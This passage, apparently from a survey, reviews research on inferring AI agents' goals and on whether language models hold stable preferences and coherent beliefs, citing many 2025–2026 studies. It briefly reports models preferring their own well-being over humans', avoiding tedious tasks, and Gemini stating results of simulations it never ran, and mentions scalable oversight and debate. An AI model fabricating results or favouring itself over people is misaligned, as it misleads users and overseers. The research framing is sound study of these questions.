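Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between betting on a new digit of π and taking a sure payment $x$ that varies. The hypothesis "take the sure payment, and expect $x$" always predicts the payoff correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least $x$. The hypothesis "bet on the digit, and expect slightly less than 1/2" earns more on average than it predicts, so the agent's estimates must also approach at least 1/2. Since the agent can't overestimate forever, it has to earn the larger of the two amounts on average.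 It can do that only by betting on the digit when $x$ is below 1/2 and taking the sure payment when $x$ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of cases.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the advice of the winner, which pays its bid and collects the resulting reward. A hypothesis that overestimates rewards runs out of money, but a small allowance always lets it try again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

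The theory also covers choices that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would know which option it was going to take, which would give it a reason to take the other, a contradiction. An agent that learns from the auction finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first.

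These guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent may bet badly on π for a long time, and it considers only the reward from its present decision, ignoring effects on later ones. Oesterheld and colleagues accept both limitations to get a general method of building agents, since designing a bounded-optimal agent is usually hard.

### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

The models above derive behaviour from a goal. An investigator studying an AI agent, or an assistant learning what a person wants, has to infer the goal from behaviour. If agents make mistakes, any choice could reflect either the goal or an error.

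Under logit choice, an agent with utilities of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 5$ behaves exactly like one with utilities of 5 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, so an observer cannot tell from its choices whether it is a careful agent with a mild preference or a careless one with a strong preference. The agent that began with a 10% default for the flight chose it only 23% of the time. An observer who assumed an even default and $\beta = 1$ would conclude that the agent valued the flight about 1.2 less than the train, when it actually valued the flight 1 more.

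Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour. Suppose the booking agent always chooses the cheapest trip:

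| Possible goal | Possible planner |
|---|---|
| Low fares | Chooses whatever the goal ranks highest |
| High fares | Chooses whatever the goal ranks lowest |
| Nothing at all | Books the cheapest trip regardless of the goal |

The first two agents, a rational agent with reward $R$ and a perfectly perverse agent with reward $-R$, illustrate the central result because they act alike in every situation. Watching an agent for longer doesn't reveal which kind it is, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows how the agent would act in every situation.

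Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so simplicity does not favour the rational agent over the perverse one. It may even favour an absurd explanation over the correct one. A correct account of a person would have to describe each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolates more than what they will pay for wine, while an account of the agent that wants nothing would not. However, it is a conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex, and comparisons of program length depend on the programming language.

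If an assistant cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is at least one reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

### Replies to the inseparability result

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning goals. People regularly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Assuming that an agent is at least somewhat more likely to choose better options rules out the perverse agent. Many methods for inferring goals go further and assume logit choice, but this fails when errors are systematic. Under logit choice, the traveller who plans to wait for a voucher worth 15 and then takes 10 would appear to value the 10 more. Researchers have had some success inferring particular biases of this kind together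 with the person's preferences.

Observing several environments can also help if the investigator knows what changes between them. Suppose the agent's default probability of choosing the flight is 10% because the site lists the train first. If reversing the list raises that default to 90%, the agent will choose the flight 96% of the time instead of 23%. Its odds of choosing the flight are about 0.30 in one layout and 24.5 in the other. The square root of their product is 2.72, or $e$, which at $\beta = 1$ correctly implies that the flight's utility is higher than the train's by 1. The calculation relies on the layout changing the default and not the goal.

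Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that works in a similar way. In a simple example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that condition and notes when the agent switches treatments. If the experimenter knows the agent's utility function, they can infer from the switching point how effective the agent thinks each treatment is. For agents that choose well across many such changes, the full theorem recovers a causal model of the parts of the world that affect their utility. But the theorem requires the goal to be known, and Levine notes that behaviour alone is not enough to recover both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

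Investigators can also use evidence other than choices, such as how developers trained an agent, what it says about its aims and what happens inside it. This evidence also needs interpretation. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) argues that language models can appear irrational because people evaluate them by standards that differ from their training goals. In that case, an apparent mistake in pursuing one goal may be success at another. Knowing the training goal lets investigators propose this explanation but does not prove it.

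The rational and perverse agents will make the same bookings tomorrow, so an investigator who only wants to predict bookings can use either description. The choice matters to an assistant that must decide whether to find someone lower or higher fares, and to a developer who wants to know what an agent will do once further training has removed its mistakes.

In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists predicting how powerful AI systems will act as an open problem. AISI says current forecasts combine extrapolation from existing models with calculations of what agents with unlimited or limited computation should do. It asks whether other approaches, such as behavioural economics, would predict meaningfully different behaviour.

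AISI also raises questions about two proposals for supervising AI systems. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a less capable judge reach the right answer. Researchers usually analyse this by limiting the players' computation, and AISI asks whether other models of bounded rationality would predict different outcomes. In scalable oversight, a series of AI models helps people supervise increasingly capable ones. AISI asks what "more capable" should mean here, and whether some definitions would make the approach impossible. It suggests focusing on cases where both the supervisor and the AI have limits, but the supervisor's are much tighter.

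## Do language models have stable preferences?

An investigator who only wants to predict an agent's choices needs one ranking of outcomes that continues to match those choices. Researchers have looked for such rankings in language models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these experiments, which Hadfield and Koh cite.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

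Mazeika and colleagues wrote about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed pairs of them to 23 language models and asked which outcome each model preferred. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome an average utility $\mu$ and an amount of random variation $\sigma$. The probability that the language model picks A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

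where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This resembles logit choice with a slightly different shape of noise. If A's average utility is 1 higher than B's and the two variances add up to 1, the language model picks A 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities described the models' choices well, and that the fit improved with scale. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, and models from different developers came to share similar rankings. The results held under translation into seven languages, rewording, new option labels and irrelevant text before the question. Because the differences between fitted utilities are meaningful, they could calculate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. Some of the preferences they found were unintended, including a preference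 for the model's own well-being over that of humans. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

A stricter test is whether the utilities also predict choices that researchers left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of these choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

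So a fitted ranking is a behavioural goal in a limited sense. It predicts new choices, but these are between the same outcomes and use the same form of question. Like any method that forces a choice, fitting a ranking also cannot reveal preferential gaps.

### Better versions of the same outcome

An investigator can learn more by improving one option and seeing how the choice changes, as with the discounted train ticket. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) apply this idea to outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of an outcome, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about an endangered species might start with a slightly slower decline and end with a full recovery. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and another model.

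Each model chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, with the order of the options swapped halfway. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the seven versions over one of the unrelated outcomes. A curve passes if it never falls as the version gets better.

| Model | Curves passed without reasoning | Curves passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
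| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it picked the better one 99% of the time, with or without reasoning, so its failures were not due to misunderstanding the ladders. But it might choose A over some outcome B, and then choose B over an improved version of A. Because it also prefers the improved version to A, these preferences form a cycle.

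A curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps, so passing is harder than it sounds. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean a dip at about one step in twelve, and 41.3% would mean about one in seven. Most curves rose overall. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to 80% of the data for each ladder, and in 95% of cases knowing the step improved predictions of the remaining 20%. The models therefore respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to preserve the full order.

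A curve can also pass even if the model doesn't respond to improvement. If the model prefers even the worst version of an outcome to the alternative, the curve is flat at 100%. Opus 4.6 had unusually flat curves, so its high score may partly reflect choices that were never close. It also drafted the ladders, which gave it an advantage.

An agent with preferential gaps could fail this test too. If it has no preference between A and B, or between the improved A and B, it may choose A over B and then B over the improved A without contradicting any preference. Ajayi and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so even a model with a gap would be expected to commit firmly to one answer. The firm answers they usually observed therefore do not rule out gaps. Their test shows that the choices do not follow one complete ranking, but not whether the models have inconsistent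 preferences or fewer preferences than a forced choice suggests.

The failures cluster by subject. Averaged over the models with reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing disagreements in their training texts.

### The same outcomes in another setting

Mazeika and colleagues tried rewordings that kept the model's task the same, whereas Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. In four conditions, they told five models to treat the question as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and to reason about it in that context before choosing. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question. The whole study collected more than 1.2 million choices.

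One half of the study used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and losses of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The broad order changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. This is because saving a life ranks above receiving money, and receiving money ranks above debt, in any kind of document. The order of closely ranked outcomes was less stable. On average, 61% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings.

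Exchange rates, meaning the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes, changed more. Suppose a model gives saving a life a utility of 6 and a million dollars a utility of 2 when it writes an essay, but 6 and 4 when it writes a Reddit post. The life is then worth three times as much as the money in the essay and 1.5 times as much in the post. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Between any two settings, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Sampling error explains part of the 2.47, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if the true ratio never changed.

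Changing the setting can change conclusions about safety. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings. An investigator who used only the neutral question would have missed this. The neutral question also gave the most distinctive results of any setting except the Reddit post, so its results were not an average of the others.

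In the other half of the study, Trhlik and colleagues asked which of two countries has, for example, better vibes or a higher life expectancy. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting altered the results significantly in 37% of tests. Ordinary noise did so less often, in 10% of tests for paraphrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words.

These choices violate invariance if the options are the same in every setting. Broome's reply, that a full description of an option should include the setting, is somewhat persuasive here because a model writing a video script is writing words for someone else to read aloud, and its choice may reflect a prediction of what that person would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Under either explanation, a utility function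 measured in one setting may fail to predict what the model will do in another.

### Irrelevant options and different questions

The set of options offered to a model can matter as much as the task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. A language model computes a score for every possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. If the model must answer "A" or "B", its scores for the two letters act as utilities. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly for seven models with public weights and estimated them from repeated answers for five proprietary models.

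Any pair of scores from a single menu can be interpreted as utilities, so the test is whether scores stay consistent across menus. In some respects they do. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Rankings of three portfolios contained no cycles in 86% to 100% of the cases where one was possible.

In other respects, language models' preferences are not stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Under logit choice with fixed utilities, this should not change the odds between the original two. Their index of the change is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. It ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean that the third portfolio had changed the odds by a factor of about 15. The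 models usually still ranked the original two portfolios in the same order, so the effect matters mainly when a model is close to indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster also report a completeness index, but it measures how often a model answers with one of the letters on the menu, not completeness in the usual sense. A model with many preferential gaps could score perfectly.

A related problem arises when an AI agent has to estimate someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a written description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

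A model's answers should be consistent with each other. If they imply that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a $360 flight and up to $300 for a $220 flight, the first flight leaves her $40 better off and the second $80. The price of the second flight could therefore rise by $40 before she stopped preferring it. If the model is asked directly how much that price could rise, an answer of $10 would contradict its earlier answers.

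Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out noise, and put no limits on the value an item could have. No model's answers fitted a single utility function in every one of the nine combinations of subject and user. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. The best-fitting functions still had a typical error of 2% to 5% of the price for flights and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error, so it may have failed less often because its answers varied too much for the test to reject a fit. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite items.

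Ford and colleagues' results are evidence about how models represent an assigned goal, since the answers concern the user's tastes and not the model's own. A booking agent that estimates what each trip is worth could buy a different ticket from one that compares the trips directly. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and the study tested no people, so the results do not show that models are less consistent than people.

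### Decisions under risk

An investigator who knows an agent's credences can use its choices to estimate its utilities. In the portfolio experiment the models read the risks in the question, so Buchanan and Foster could concentrate on utility. They gave each portfolio the value

$$V = m - b\,(s^2 + m^2)$$

where $m$ is the expected return in per cent, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $b$ measures aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive $b$, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Consider one portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The formula favours the riskier one if $b$ is below 0.0044. Qwen 3 14B, at 0.003, should therefore choose it, while GPT-4o, at 0.007, should take the safer one. A client who says nothing about risk would get a different investment from each model.

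In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions in which the model must also supply the probabilities. Four models read descriptions of patients and either diagnosed an illness, ruled it out, or deferred the decision. In a separate conversation, each model gave its probability that the patient was ill. From the two sets of answers, Yamin and colleagues estimated how heavily each model penalised a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

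Suppose a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, a missed illness 5 and deferring 0.4, and the model estimates a 30% chance that a patient is ill. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing, 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for ruling the illness out and 0.4 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 70%, it should diagnose.

The estimated costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, matched between 61% and 82% of its decisions. The costs that the models reported they would use matched only 24% to 60%. So the costs estimated from choices described each model's policy better than its own account did, which supports economists' habit of trusting what people choose over what they say. The match is weaker evidence for the estimated costs where a model deferred almost every time, because many cost functions would predict that.

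When Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the question, the models' decisions became much more consistent and matched the newly estimated utilities in 85% to 100% of cases. But the utilities had changed, and the models deferred less, as if they assigned deferral a lower utility than before. New information should change only an agent's credences, but here it affected the utilities too. An investigator therefore cannot always estimate a model's utilities with one prompt and combine them with probabilities from another.

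### Assigning a chosen preference

Developers may care less about a model's default preferences if they can replace them. Yamin and colleagues tried to do this by instructing models what penalty to assign to each kind of mistake. The estimated penalties usually moved towards the requested ones, but often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

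Buchanan and Foster instead trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios as an investor with a given level of risk aversion would. They used two levels, one close to zero and one at 0.0045. For each menu of portfolios, they calculated the odds that such an investor would choose each one, and trained the model to reproduce those odds. They report that its later portfolio choices matched the targets closely.

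Training can therefore turn an assigned preference into a behavioural one, at least for a narrow choice that a formula describes. The traveller's request for a good trip is much broader. To train a model on her preferences in the same way, a developer would need a formula for them. Someone would also have to test whether a model trained to be cautious with portfolios is cautious about tight flight connections too.

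### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

Choosing an outcome on a questionnaire is different from working to bring it about. If a traveller says she would rather visit Lisbon than Oslo, we expect her to save harder for a trip to Lisbon. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models also work harder for the outcomes they say they prefer, using the seven models whose choices they had predicted well.

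The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing the prizes.

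| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons it won | Significant combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An added instruction to try hard | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work compared with offering nothing. Telling them to try hard did improve it, which shows that the models were capable of better work and that the judges could recognise it. Entries written under that instruction were also longer and used rarer words.

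An expected utility maximiser might still ignore the prize if it doubted that the sponsor existed or thought that extra effort would not affect who won. The less preferred prizes were also mostly good things, such as saving the lives of people of a lower-ranked nationality, so both versions gave the model some reason to try. The models did respond when the sponsor planned to fund something harmful, and their entries then won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than an effect of the fitted ranking.

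This is the clearest evidence against treating fitted utilities as a general goal. The ranking predicts which of two outcomes a model will say it prefers, but the model does not appear to use its abilities to bring about the higher-ranked one. Preferences may still affect behaviour that is more like answering the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences might also have more effect in longer tasks, where an agent chooses its own steps, than in a single piece of writing.

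### Choosing work and then doing it

People sometimes say one thing and do another, so economists prefer experiments in which participants' choices have real consequences for them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalent experiment on 20 language models. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to begin the one it picked.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When output lengths were matched, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. A general preference for writing less would not explain the difference.

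In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. They favoured explanations of concepts over relationship advice and product recommendations, and strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that they would reject such a question in favour of an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time. Their strongest preference was for questions that Wang and colleagues had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they want. That text is mostly contemplative prose about subjects such as memory and attention.

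These preferences are hard to explain as assigned goals. Customers want AI systems to do tedious work, so a developer would have no reason to teach a model to avoid it. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, but they could not trace where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models before post-training. Language models also labelled the questions, and their labels agreed only moderately on features such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be.

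The results are consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's if models have preferences about what they do but care much less about what happens afterwards. A booking agent might prefer explaining a fare to sorting 200 fares, but not try any harder for a traveller whose trip will fund a good cause. Neither experiment tests whether a model will accept tedious work because it leads to an outcome the model prefers, which would look most like pursuing a goal.

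A third experiment used professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate, though they agreed with one another less about tasks than about questions. Wang and colleagues stopped each response after about 300 tokens to save money, so the experiment shows which tasks the models would start but not whether they do their preferred tasks better.

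### Does capability bring coherence?

Mazeika and colleagues reported that more capable models have more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues say they have confirmed this, while Ajayi and colleagues say their results do not support it. The studies use "coherent" for different properties.

| Study | What it counts as coherent | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Few cycles and a good fit | Improves |
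| Wang and colleagues | Few cycles | Improves for questions, unclear for professional tasks |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Better versions win at least as often | No steady improvement |
| Trhlik and colleagues | The same ranking in every setting | The most capable model changed most often |

A test for cycles picks three options at random, and these are usually far apart in value. A model is unlikely to form a cycle from a nuclear war, a kayak and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The steps of a ladder are closer together, and some are close in value to the outcome they are compared with, so a small inconsistency is enough to reverse a choice. A model that forms few cycles among random outcomes can therefore still form many among similar ones.

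Position bias also contributes to the trend in cycles. Weaker models often favour whichever option comes first (or second), which can produce cycles even if a model has no preferences at all. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67. After Wang and colleagues removed the models with a strong position bias, it was −0.60, and a second measure, based only on the models' rank order, was no longer significant. With the same models removed, the correlation on the professional tasks was −0.25, which chance could easily explain. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, since a cycle leaves a model open to a money pump whatever caused it. But a model may produce fewer cycles because it has lost its position bias, without having acquired deeper values.

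The ladder results are weak evidence in the other direction. The main comparison is between three sizes of GPT-5.4, and the middle one did best. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may itself make preferences more coherent. Reasoning helped all three sizes, and the smallest model with reasoning passed more curves than the largest without it. However, reasoning made GLM-4.5-Hybrid worse.

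Trhlik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to its setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least. For the 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude's changes in rank were statistically significant, compared with 12% of Llama's. But the average change was almost the same, at 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. A likely explanation is that Claude's choices vary less at random, which makes a change of the same size easier to detect. However, Claude's exchange rates changed more, by a median factor of 3.68, compared with 1.69 for Llama's.

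Weak preferences can also look stable. In the portfolio experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was the model least affected by irrelevant options, but its scores also responded least to differences in return and risk. They moved about a fortieth as much as those of Gemma 4 31B, the model most affected by irrelevant options. An index based on changes in the odds will make a model look more stable if it hardly distinguishes between its options.

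A model could improve on cycles and ladders while becoming more dependent on context. Suppose it recommends the cheapest trips in a student newspaper and the fastest in a business magazine. Its ranking within each publication could be free of cycles, and every discount could make a trip more likely to be recommended, yet no single ranking would fit both publications. More capable models might show this pattern if they are better at judging what each setting calls for, but five models are too few to establish such a trend.

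## Do language models have consistent beliefs?

A model that recommends the train in one setting and the flight in another might have different goals in each, or the same goals but different beliefs about which trip will go smoothly. In the earlier example, a flight that leaves has a utility of 1 and a night at the airport has a utility of 0, so the booking agent should fly whenever its credence that the flight will leave is higher than the train's utility. An agent that books the train may give it a utility of 0.75 and have a credence of 0.6, or give it a utility of 0.95 and have a credence of 0.9. We can infer from the purchase only that the train's utility is higher than the agent's credence that the flight will leave.

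Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities as well as decisions when they estimated costs from diagnoses. Their method assumes that the probability a model states is close to the one that guides its decisions.

### What would count as a belief?

Researchers have looked for a model's credences in several places:

- A stated probability is a number the model writes, such as "70%". *BASIL* (2025), which studies sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), defines a model's beliefs this way.
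- A word probability is the one the model computes for a possible next word. After "The flight will be", it might give "late" a probability of 0.3. This number depends on how people write as well as on how often flights are late.
- An internal representation is a pattern in the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers look for one with a probe, a separate model that tries to tell from those numbers alone whether a statement is true.

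Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, favour looking inside the model because the usual ways of getting honest credences from people rely on payment, which a language model can't receive and might not want. Under one such scheme, a person who reports a credence of $x$ in a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents for reporting 0.7 but only 70 cents for reporting 1.

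They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and rephrasing a claim does not change it.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

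No single standard is enough to show that a representation inside a language model is a belief. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A representation could also be coherent but track what most Westerners believe rather than what the model believes. To test whether the model uses a representation, researchers can alter it so that it marks a true claim as false, and check whether the model's answers get worse.

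Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs by studying only a model's behaviour. But outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many leading models, so several recent experiments apply the standards of coherence and use to models' statements and choices.

### Two tests of coherence

One test of consistency is whether an agent would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a flight will leave on time and 0.6 that it will not. If it will pay $0.60 for a $1 bet on each claim, it spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1, losing $0.20 whatever happens. The test assumes that the agent has precise credences, and an agent with a set of probabilities might refuse both bets.

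The other test concerns how the agent expects its credences to change. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 and is about to check the airline's punctuality record, which it thinks has an even chance of raising that credence to 0.8. It must then expect to fall to 0.4 otherwise, because ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. If it expected to fall only to 0.5, its average future credence would be 0.65, and it should already have moved there. For a claim $A$ and possible pieces of evidence $E_j$, exactly one of which will turn up, the rule is

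$$P(A) = \sum_j P(A \mid E_j)\, P(E_j)$$

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a version of this rule, the martingale property, as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning from data whose order does not matter. It cites 2024 experiments in which Falck and colleagues found that language models violated the property.

Neither test requires the investigator to know whether the flight will leave. An agent can pass both and still be wrong about every flight.

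### The same question in separate conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for sure losses in three models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether equivalent claims got equal probabilities, and whether a claim ever got a higher probability than something it implies. For instance, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%.

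When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule allowed a sure loss in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists between conversations.

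The single-conversation result is weaker evidence of a settled belief, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.6 can subtract it from 1 and answer 0.4 to the opposite question. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) makes a related distinction using a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly chooses something for the user to guess. A model that chose a horse and confirmed that it was a large animal with hooves could switch to a cow without contradicting any of its answers.

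### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between beliefs and actions on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They used GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each task they sampled 200 cases, with five repetitions. As in their work on costs, they asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that stating the probability could not influence the decision.

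If a model's stated probability includes all its information about a patient, its decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of illness but diagnoses only one group as ill. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the decisions reflected information that the 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though usually by a small margin. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models.

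Decisions should also move towards diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did so in nine combinations, and six more were consistent with a weaker version of this condition. Only Llama on the fever task violated it. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its decisions could have come from a nearly rational agent that held the stated probabilities as its beliefs. The result holds for any fixed utility function over actions and outcomes, and allows the kind of random choice found in logit models. But a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

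The researchers then applied the rule about expected changes by asking the models for the probability of illness, the probability of illness given each possible value of another fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The models' answers were usually less consistent with one another than those of a statistical model trained on the data. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one, so a model's stated probabilities can meet the standard of use better than the standard of coherence.

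### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, studied word probabilities in models that had not gone through post-training. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author, who might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. For two possible answers $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

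$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the model moved, and the right side is how far it should have moved. Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the two rose with model size, for instance from 0.66 for a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But every model moved too little. At the larger Llama's average rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 would multiply them by only about 2.9. The largest model tested had about 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues also caution that word probabilities may not measure the beliefs that guide action.

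Filbry and colleagues tested stated probabilities in newer models. In one task, the model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, and the prompt supplied every probability it needed. Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the correct ones. On average, the probability they finally assigned to the true protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent's performance.

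A harder version required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without tools it reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct answer.

These results show that a model can do Bayesian updating when someone gives it the inputs. But a booking agent that reads a complaint about an airline has to estimate for itself how likely that complaint would be if the airline were reliable. Filbry and colleagues' other task, a guessing game about animals, is closer to the booking agent's situation, because they compared each model's conclusions with those implied by its own judgements about the answers. Reasoning helped there too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

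### Long conversations and reading

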